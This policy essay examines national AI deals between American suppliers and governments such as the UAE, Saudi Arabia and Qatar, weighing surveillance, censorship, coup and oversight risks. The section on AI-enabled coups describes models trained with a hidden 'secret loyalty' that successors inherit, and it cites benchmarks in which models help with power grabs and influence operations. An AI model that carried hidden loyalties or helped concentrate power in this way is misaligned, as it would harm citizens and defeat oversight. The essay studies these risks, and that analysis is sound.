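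Freedom House scores countries out of 100 and rates them as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The table gives the ratings from its 2025 edition.

| Country | Rating | What the government or a national company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | Licensed chips for Humain; a planned national deployment of Grok |
| UAE | Not Free | Licence-free chips for approved buyers; OpenAI models run locally |
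| Qatar | Not Free | Chips promised through 2028 |
| Kazakhstan | Not Free | OpenAI education partnership |
| Singapore | Partly Free | OpenAI laboratory and training |
| Chile | Free | Non-binding memorandum with OpenAI |
| Estonia | Free | ChatGPT pilot for students |
| Germany | Free | OpenAI models through a local cloud (planned) |
| United Kingdom | Free | Memorandum with OpenAI; local data storage |

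The three Gulf states each score 25 or less, yet they have the largest deals on the list. A poor record on political freedom therefore does not prevent a state from being favoured.

The Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, which would make them attractive hosts under any form of government. Deals of this kind also tend to involve countries that need permission to import advanced chips. A German company can import Nvidia's best chips without a licence or an announcement from the Commerce Department, so its purchases don't appear in a comparison like this one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Washington or the suppliers prefer autocracies.

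The ratings also describe a whole political system, so they cannot show whether the Abu Dhabi office that checks food permits treats importers fairly, or whether an agency in a Free country is misusing a model. To learn how the deals affect political freedom, researchers would need to know which agencies use the models and for what, and almost none of that is public.

### The case for supplying authoritarian partners

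Supporters' usual first argument is that if American companies refuse to sell, these governments will buy Chinese systems or run open-weight models, and will then be free of American conditions. According to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box" as a combination of Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and trained models for buyers without much technical skill. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, argues that early contracts are hard to undo because switching gets more expensive each year, and that the first system's assumptions about governance tend to outlast the contract.

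If a Gulf ministry spends five years building its procedures around an American model whose contract sets weak conditions on surveillance, those conditions will also be hard to tighten.

Supporters also say that engagement preserves leverage. The UAE provides some evidence, because G42 made an expensive concession to Washington by removing its Chinese hardware while it was seeking American technology. That concession concerned China, though, and no comparable one on domestic surveillance is known, apart from the reported ban in G42's agreement with Microsoft.

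The remaining arguments are about money and public services. Lawfare describes how export controls on China "tax the very companies the country relies on" for its technological lead, and the same reasoning applies to lost sales in the Gulf. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* calls for the programme to support American employment. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, welcomed the OpenAI agreements as proof that advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce each other. The Emirati press is not free to disagree, but residents do benefit from getting a permit in a day instead of a week.

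### Whether Chinese models are a real substitute

The claim that these governments would get models elsewhere is partly right. Chinese models trailed American ones by "only a few months" in mid-2026, according to Lawfare. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in January that the average gap since 2023 was about seven months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a government can download one for free. If OpenAI refused to sell a government its latest model, the refusal would therefore delay that government by less than a year.

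The delay would hardly matter for a lot of government work, because a model from early 2026 can translate letters, summarise files and sort messages by topic. The delay matters more for tasks at the edge of what models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software, where a few months' lead could decide whether an attack works.

Chips are much harder to replace. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. The reported ceiling for the UAE alone was 500,000 American chips a year. Huawei's output has presumably grown since, but there is no public sign of a Chinese offer to the Gulf close to the scale of Stargate UAE. A government that turned to Chinese models would probably still run them on American chips, so Washington would keep most of its influence.

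The substitution argument, that a government refused by one supplier will turn to another, is strong for a ministry that wants a competent chatbot but weak for a state that wants a gigawatt of computing power. Free models are good enough for routine surveillance, so critics can't expect a refusal to sell models to prevent it. Supporters of huge chip exports can't justify them by pointing to those free models, because nobody else can yet supply as many chips.

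Supporters also have trouble combining this argument with the one about leverage, because each weakens the other. A threat to withdraw an American system would achieve little if the Gulf government using it could easily replace it. For the threat to work, the government must expect to lose a lot by switching, and in that case Washington could demand more before selling. Both arguments can still hold to some extent, since replacing a system takes time even when a good alternative exists.

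Governments and suppliers also have options besides selling or refusing to sell. For countries that are not close allies, IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US Commerce Department to prioritise cloud services run by American companies. The customer would use the chips without possessing them. The American operator could cut off an abusive agency, but it would first have to find out about the abuse.

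### Dario Amodei and Gulf money

The best-known statement of unease from inside the industry is a July 2025 memo to staff from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Wired published. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and that this would probably enrich dictators. He called the idea that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

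In the memo, Amodei stood by Anthropic's earlier opposition to building large training clusters in the Middle East. He argued that authoritarian governments could use control over the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. It is fair to treat hosting differently from a non-controlling investment, because a host government can send police into a data centre on its territory, while a shareholder gets a share of the profits but cannot download a model.

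Amodei warned that investors gain soft power when a company hopes they will invest again. He proposed that Anthropic take as much money as it could get without conditions and refuse any further demands from the investors, though it might have to do so when it most needed their money.

The memo also complicates the argument that Gulf money helps the United States stay ahead. Amodei presented the investment partly as a response to competitors. Anthropic would have preferred that no AI company depend on Gulf capital, but once the others had it, going without became a serious disadvantage. If every American company takes the money because its rivals do, much of it pays for competition among them. Some of it still buys extra research and computing power, so the United States does benefit, but less than the size of the investments suggests.

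Amodei's position was in line with Anthropic's commercial interests. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had announced plans for Stargate UAE two months before the memo, so a rule against Gulf data centres would have hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic's next funding round within two months of the memo.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he was less worried about undemocratic countries that host large data centres than about China, because the hosts can't develop frontier models themselves. But he noted that they could seize the data centres and use the AI inside for their own purposes. For a company with Stargate UAE's exposure, this risk makes the terms of hosting more important than who its shareholders are.

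### Selling AI services from Abu Dhabi

The UAE intends to share some of this computing power with users abroad. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). This would be onward supply, in which a recipient country resells or provides AI services to customers elsewhere. Xiao said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. G42 named no overseas customers and gave no forecast of export revenue in its announcement of the campus.

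When it announced Stargate UAE, OpenAI similarly claimed that the cluster could serve a 2,000-mile radius and reach "up to half the world’s population", according to Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* (2025). That looks too high. The circle includes Pakistan, Iran, Egypt, Turkey and most of India, but it stops well short of eastern China and most of South-East Asia. By a rough count, about 2.5 billion people live within it, a bit under a third of the world's population.

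The radius isn't a technical limit either. A signal takes roughly a thirtieth of a second to travel 2,000 miles through optical fibre and back, while a model may take several seconds to answer. A ministry in Jordan would barely notice whether its chatbot ran in Abu Dhabi or Frankfurt. It would choose Abu Dhabi because of the price, the availability of chips, or close ties between the two governments.

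The Emirati government may also need much of the capacity. In April 2026 it set a target of using AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, EconoTimes reports. Only 200 megawatts of the cluster are close to opening, so large exports are probably some years away.

Washington's export programme gives the UAE limited help in becoming a regional supplier. Under the April call for proposals, a foreign company can provide the main hardware or the model for an official package only if the package is for its own country. G42 could therefore do this for the UAE but not for Jordan. It could still join an American-led group in a smaller role, or sell to Jordan without official promotion.

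### Data embassies

A foreign government might hesitate to put its records under Emirati law. A data embassy, like the one in Luxembourg that holds Estonia's backups, is meant to solve this by putting the data under the customer country's law. France and the UAE agreed in February 2025 to set up "virtual data embassies" in both countries.

Saudi Arabia has gone furthest in spelling out how this might work. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government could run a data centre for its own use under its own law. In the second, an approved company could run one under an agreement between the two states. In the third, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that Saudi authorities had designated, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders.

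Such a law would protect a customer from a routine Saudi search warrant. It would protect the customer much less in a serious dispute, because Saudi Arabia could repeal the law or ignore the agreement while the servers were still on its soil. A data embassy can give Jordan jurisdiction over Jordanian records, but not control over the American model that processes them.

### Whose rules bind a third country's ministry

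Suppose Jordan's tax authority uses an OpenAI model that runs in Abu Dhabi and buys the service from a G42 company. At least five sets of rules could apply to this use.

| Rules | Why they might apply | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy | OpenAI supplies the model | It has to reach Jordan through G42's contract |
| US export law | The chips and the supplier are American | The published limits on remote users mainly concern China |
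| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | It reportedly requires permission to share technology with other governments | The text is secret, and it may not cover OpenAI's models |
| Emirati law | The machines are in the UAE | Jordanians have no say in it |
| Jordanian law | The authority and the taxpayers are in Jordan | Jordanian inspectors can't enter the site |

OpenAI's policy comes closest to controlling how the model is used. OpenAI would have to approve if G42 gave the authority direct access to the model, but it might not know that the customer was in Jordan if G42 sold a finished tax application.

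American export law would add little. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions through "data centers in third countries" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule would apply to a Shanghai company that rented enough chips in Abu Dhabi, but not to a Jordanian agency that rented them, whatever it used them for.

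Emirati law might matter most to the taxpayers, because Emirati investigators could try to get their records from the local company. The UAE's 2021 data protection law would help them little, since it does not cover personal data that security and judicial authorities hold. Without a data embassy, the Jordanian government would have to rely on encryption, its contract with G42 and good relations with Abu Dhabi.

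A Jordanian whose file was misused could complain in Jordan, and a court there could order the tax authority to stop. The court would have much more trouble getting logs from a G42 subsidiary, and OpenAI might hold no logs if the service ran under zero data retention.

Jordan would also depend on the relationship between Washington and G42, in which it has no part. If Washington suspended G42's access over a breach involving China, the tax authority could lose its service overnight without having broken any rule.

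## What misuse the deals make possible

AI companies work to make their models follow instructions reliably because customers pay for that, but this makes a model's safety depend on who the customer is. A security ministry that wants to watch its critics has always needed analysts to read the messages, engineers to build the database and officials to sign the orders. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or call a journalist, as people in Israeli intelligence did in the Microsoft case. A model doing the same work refuses only what its supplier trained it to refuse, and it doesn't alert journalists or anyone else.

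### How often models refuse to help someone take power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) measured how often 24 American and Chinese models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. The models refused 3.1% of requests that would only benefit the user, 14.5% of those that would only weaken somebody else, and 23.6% of those that would do both, such as a plan to take over a rival's licence. When a request of this last kind was at the expense of a whole society, they refused 41.3% of the time.

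Many of the requests concern office politics or fiction, and none specifies an illegal method, so a helpful answer is often harmless and these rates shouldn't be read as failure rates. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have affected the results. Still, the models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Across all requests, the models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, so a ministry that gets a refusal could try a different supplier.

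A ministry attempting a power grab has little reason to say so when it can ask the model for one routine task at a time.

### The argument about seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if obedient AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers, civil servants and the rest of the workforce, a small group or even one person could seize a country without those people's cooperation. Even dictators depend on them now, which spreads some power through society. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, also discussed the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

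The authors are mainly concerned with future systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They describe three dangers:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI workers, including military robots, could obey one leader where human staff would have divided loyalties.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone could train a model to pursue a hidden agenda while it appears to serve the public. Its successors could inherit the agenda if it helps to build them.
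- **Exclusive access:** a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

Some researchers argue that a leader could begin a coup without robots, by using loyal AI in the civil service to censor, spy on and target opponents until the leader no longer answers to anyone.

The scenario requires governments to let AI do a great deal of work unsupervised, and armies have good reasons not to. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that takes the danger seriously, expresses hope that militaries will be cautious but warns that competition could rush them. It adds that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country because the rest of the army stayed out of it.

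Readers of the online summary raised other objections. One argued that stopping a human takeover could do more harm than good if that takeover would have prevented a much worse one by AI. The reply was that many precautions, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties, reduce both risks. Another reader worried that leaders would use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies. That objection also applies to sovereign AI, since a government could cite the danger of foreign control to demand a model's weights and then face fewer outside checks on its own conduct.

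A government that rents its model from abroad can't easily plant a secret loyalty in it, because the supplier does the training. It has more reason to fear a loyalty planted by the supplier or by someone who tampered with the supplier's work, though there is no public evidence of this in any national deal. The government doesn't get exclusive access either. The UAE's local service, for example, runs older models than OpenAI sells elsewhere.

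Singular loyalty, meaning AI that serves only the ruler, is the danger that best fits these deals, and it doesn't require superhuman AI. An established autocrat doesn't need a coup but does need people willing to do unpleasant work, and a model could reduce the number needed. Renting a model provides a check that building one at home would not, because a ruler who had replaced human analysts with OpenAI's models would depend on OpenAI and Washington to keep them running. This check works only if one of them discovers the abuse and is willing to act.

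A coup in a partner country would also leave the new rulers with access to the model, because the ministry's login details would still work. The supplier would have to decide whether the new rulers were still the customer it had signed with, and none of the terms published so far appears to include a way to decide this.

### Reading communications at scale

Governments have been able to collect messages cheaply for years, but reading them has been expensive. Keyword searches miss sarcasm, dialect and nicknames for the ruler. Human analysts catch these, but they are slow and costly. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI's contribution to surveillance is to dramatically reduce the cost and labour that older methods required.

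Sorting messages by political content doesn't need a frontier model. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites research showing that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could help build usable text classifiers from a few examples. It cites a warning that this could help identify political dissent at scale. A frontier model can also follow a conversation over several weeks, work out who people mean by "the uncle", and write a summary for an officer who doesn't speak the language.

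By a rough calculation, a national data centre could process billions of messages a day. QAI, Qatar's state AI company, may get up to 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip processes 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each message takes 500 tokens, including the instructions and the model's answer, the daily capacity is 100,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ÷ 500, or about 17 billion messages. Qatar has about 3 million residents, so this is about 5,800 messages a day for each of them.

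The assumed speed is too low for current hardware. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports an industry benchmark in which 288 chips running the DeepSeek-R1 model reached 1,555,110 tokens a second, or about 5,400 per chip.

| Speed per chip | Share of the 100,000 chips | Messages a day | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens a second (assumed) | 100% | 17 billion | 5,800 |
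| 1,000 tokens a second (assumed) | 1% | 173 million | 58 |
| 5,400 tokens a second (benchmark) | 100% | 93 billion | 31,000 |
| 5,400 tokens a second (benchmark) | 1% | 930 million | 310 |

Even the 288 chips in the benchmark could process about 90 messages a day for every resident of Qatar. Reading that many messages would take more than 90,000 people working eight hours a day at ten seconds per message. A cap on chip exports would have to be extremely low to prevent monitoring on this scale. Software improvements also keep raising the capacity of chips already delivered. NVIDIA says the same type of system processed up to 2.7 times as many tokens on this benchmark as it had six months earlier.

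These figures only measure capacity. Nothing public suggests that Qatar plans to use its chips this way, and the chips will have many other uses. The benchmark is only a rough guide. It counts the text a model writes, whereas a monitoring system would mostly read, which is usually faster. But real data centres rarely match benchmark performance.

A government would also have to obtain the messages. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which hides message content from the phone company. Without access to people's phones, the state would be limited to public posts, ordinary text messages and whatever local companies hand over. Errors would also be a problem, because if the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, running it on the 288 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. That error rate would be unacceptable to a court, but it might not matter to a security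 agency that only wanted to frighten people.

OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance is the restriction that applies most directly to such monitoring, though a law authorising the monitoring could weaken the ban. The published chip conditions don't cover the monitoring, and the model's refusals would do little to stop it.

Whoever ran the model would have the best chance of noticing the misuse, because hundreds of millions of short, nearly identical requests every day would show up in usage records even if nobody read the prompts. If the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own chips, only its own staff would be likely to notice.

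### Censorship and official persuasion

Chinese censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people organise. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots make a similar distinction. The researchers gave ten models requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. In a separate experiment, the Chinese models refused more often when a request would help people mobilise, even peacefully and in support of the government.

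A model can refuse to help write a leaflet, which is a kind of censorship that older tools couldn't provide. A social network, for example, can delete a leaflet after somebody posts it. Refusals are also harder to detect, because only the person who asked sees them, whereas researchers can count deleted posts.

The study can't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, since the models also differ in their training data and design. It is relevant to national versions because a restriction trained into the weights spreads with every copy of the model, while a filter on a hosted service affects only the people who use that service. So if OpenAI ever has to apply Emirati speech law in a UAE version of ChatGPT, a filter would do less damage elsewhere.

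With a frontier model, one official can produce a thousand persuasive comments, each in the voice of a different person. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on material from more than 2,100 real information operations linked to authoritarian states. Most of the models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down. The benchmark covers campaigns aimed at other countries, but writing fake comments for a domestic audience is much the same task.

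Anthropic's policy forbids finding content to censor on a government's behalf, and OpenAI's red lines rule out manipulation. Both rightly allow a ministry to draft an honest press release. Social networks are best placed to detect fake accounts because they can see which accounts act together, while an ordinary reader has almost no way to tell that an account is fake.

### Cyber operations

A government that wants to hack phones can already buy the tools. In 2016 DarkMatter, the Emirati firm whose hacking work CSIS described, bought Karma, a tool that could break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Karma worked only during certain periods in 2016 and 2017, according to *The Great iPwn* (2020), a report by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto.

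A frontier model could help a state find new software flaws to exploit when old ones stop working. It could also make the state less dependent on spyware companies and the governments that license them. Citizen Lab notes a report that Israel prohibited the spyware company NSO Group from doing business with Qatar. Such a ban would be much less effective if the customer could rent a model that finds flaws.

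Suppliers' safeguards are probably strongest against cyberattacks, because a classifier can flag a request for working attack code as dangerous without any other context. OpenAI's published cybersecurity plan lists "visibility and control in deployment" as one of its five pillars, and no Gulf state is on the company's published list of partners with special cyber access. A state could try an open-weight model instead, but it would be some months behind the suppliers' models.

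People are less likely to find out that a government has used a model to read their messages than that it has put spyware on their phones. Spyware can leave traces on a phone, which specialists can sometimes link to an operator, while a model reading messages on a government server leaves none there. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker* lists legal challenges and formal complaints over spyware.

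### Automated administration

A minister might order a residence office to stop renewing permits for the relatives of an exile. A clerk who dislikes the order might lose the file, ask for the instruction in writing or warn the family. A model given the same order would probably apply it to every file, unless its training led it to refuse.

Ordinary software can already block a list of names. A language model can also apply a vague rule, such as one against applicants whose posts "suggest disloyalty", to thousands of pages of text. Until now, people had to do this, and their discretion has been a check on bad orders.

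OpenAI's July principles address this quite well on paper. OpenAI says it won't support systems that automatically trigger decisions with direct consequences for a person's rights, liberty or access to essential services. It also says human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal" and recognises that reviewers may defer to the system or lack the time to question it. But to find out whether officials exercise any judgement, someone would have to visit the office and watch them use the system. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, so only someone who could compare many files would see a pattern of officials deferring to the system.

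Democracies face this danger too. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which a government automates its administration for efficiency and then hands it on to a successor that may be autocratic. Standard procedures and logs make open violations easier to detect and undo, but they also make review more predictable, so insiders can learn how to get around it. The paper doesn't estimate how likely an autocratic successor is in any particular country, but it gives Estonia and Britain a reason to consider what a worse government could do with the systems they are now building.

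Officials' discretion can also harm people, since a clerk who might protect an exile's family might also take a bribe or favour a cousin. For a food importer in Abu Dhabi, a system that applies the published rules to everyone could easily be fairer than one that depends on a clerk's judgment. The risk of misuse is greatest where a decision can take away someone's home or freedom and there is no independent appeal.

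### What suppliers have caught states doing

Suppliers have found government-linked users attempting several of these misuses. In October 2025, IT Brew (2025) summarised an OpenAI report on people linked to Chinese government entities, some of whom had tried to use ChatGPT for large-scale monitoring of social media. The following February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider effort to suppress dissent.

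OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes a request that ChatGPT refused only in part. A group of users, whose language suggested ties to Chinese public security, asked for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. Another group, probably working at a private company with provincial governments as clients, asked for insults aimed at a well-known dissident, which the model refused to write. The report also notes that Chinese government entities had earlier sought help with a proposal to track the travel of people categorised as "Uyghur-related".

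The influence work in that report seems to have had little effect. OpenAI put it in the lowest category of its impact scale because most posts got little or no engagement. In August, OpenAI banned another group of accounts, this time from Russia, that had been promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

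The reports are good evidence that state employees try to use commercial models for surveillance and propaganda, but weaker evidence of how much the models help, because OpenAI can describe only the cases it caught. Users can also switch suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an actor OpenAI had already disrupted to an operation exposed by Anthropic. OpenAI has also reported that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models run on local machines, where no American company can see the prompts.

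None of these cases involved a government with a national AI deal. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so the Chinese users in the June report were already breaking its rules by hiding their location. OpenAI could also read what they typed. A partner ministry would be a legitimate customer, perhaps with zero data retention, so OpenAI would find it harder to detect misuse and would have more to lose by publishing the case.

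### The surveillance record of partner governments

Saudi Arabia and the UAE, two of the most favoured partners, have a documented history of hacking their critics. In July and August 2020, government operatives used NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to break into 36 personal phones of staff at the television network Al Jazeera. Citizen Lab traced 18 of the phones to an operator it linked with "medium confidence" to Saudi Arabia, and 15 to one it linked with the same confidence to the UAE. One phone was in both groups. Pegasus could record calls and sound in the room, take pictures and probably track the phone's location.

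The UAE reportedly used the hacking tool Karma against hundreds of targets, including Al Jazeera's chairman. The Washington Post reported, according to Kenyon at Citizen Lab, that an Emirati agency put Pegasus spyware on the phone of Jamal Khashoggi's wife months before the Saudi journalist was murdered in 2018. American intelligence officials told the Post that senior Emirati officials had approved a 2017 hack that planted false quotations attributed to Qatar's ruler on the Qatari state news agency. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have denied spying with Pegasus, according to TRT World.

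Several of these operations targeted Qatar, so it would be unfair to attribute them to "the Gulf" as a whole. The incidents are also several years old and involved spyware rather than language models.

Citizen Lab says that Gulf governments reportedly paid spyware companies high premiums for special services, including analysis of captured intelligence. The Saudi and Emirati security services may therefore have wanted a language model for this work, had one been available. Language models can easily analyse stolen messages, and a national deal could make that analysis cheap. This is the closest link between the spyware record and the deals, but it is an inference about what these agencies could do and does not show that they have done it.

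### The benefits and the lack of proof

There appears to be no public evidence that any government has used a national AI deal to spy on, censor or persecute people. That is somewhat reassuring in Britain or Estonia, where journalists, courts and opposition politicians would have a fair chance of discovering such misuse, but much less so in the UAE. Most of the deals are also too new for their record to be very informative.

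Most of the documented uses are routine and useful, such as checking food permits, tutoring students and helping officials with paperwork. Governments that want to repress people were doing so before they had these models, and they could use free models without signing a deal. A deal therefore probably increases the danger most when it supplies something scarce, such as a very large number of chips.

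National deals could spread power more widely. 80,000 Hours lists building data centres in democracies outside the United States as one way to stop a few people from controlling the most capable AI. That argument supports building in Canada or Germany but not putting the largest foreign site in Abu Dhabi, even though a site there also slightly reduces the American government's control.

Martorell and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Chinese models in how often they refused to help shift power. This finding doesn't support the claim, often made by supporters of the deals, that a customer is better off with an American model's safeguards than with a Chinese model. If American models are safer in a ministry's hands, it is because of the contract, the monitoring and the supplier's ability to switch them off, so a deal without those has little advantage over a free download.

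### OpenAI's support for oversight bodies

In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products to "democratic government oversight bodies", the public institutions that are supposed to catch this sort of misuse. It also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine a model's inputs, its outputs and the other software it used when it contributed to a government decision. The reviewers would keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible.

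This addresses a real problem, because a parliamentary committee with six staff can't read the records of a system that handles a million files. The reviewers could, for example, use software to find officials who approved every recommendation within seconds, and then question them. The money is modest, though, and credits would make the reviewers customers of the company whose product they are examining. The tools would also be useless if an agency kept no records or withheld them, unless the reviewers had the legal power to compel it to keep and share them.

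As announced, the initiative doesn't cover states without democratic oversight. OpenAI names no recipient countries, but its wording seems to exclude the three Gulf governments, with good reason. In an autocracy, auditors answer to the ruler, so better auditing tools might help the ruler control officials without making the ruler more accountable to citizens. Still, OpenAI's help goes to countries that already have some protection, while the largest deals are in countries that have very little.

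OpenAI says it is not an oversight body and shouldn't act as one. But its July principles also say it should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use", and that some countries' legal frameworks may need to change first. Applied strictly, this standard would keep its models out of Emirati and Saudi security agencies. The same document allows "carefully structured engagement" where oversight is underdeveloped, including in sensitive settings where OpenAI has limited visibility into how its models are used. A security agency could then use a model without effective oversight while OpenAI sees little of what the agency does with it.

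OpenAI's contract with the American military suggests a partial substitute for independent oversight. OpenAI says it provides the models only through the cloud, keeps full discretion over its safety systems and has its own security-cleared staff involved. It could require the same terms of any foreign security agency that has no independent overseer. A Gulf intelligence service might well refuse to let an American company's employees watch it work, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it would then turn down the deal.
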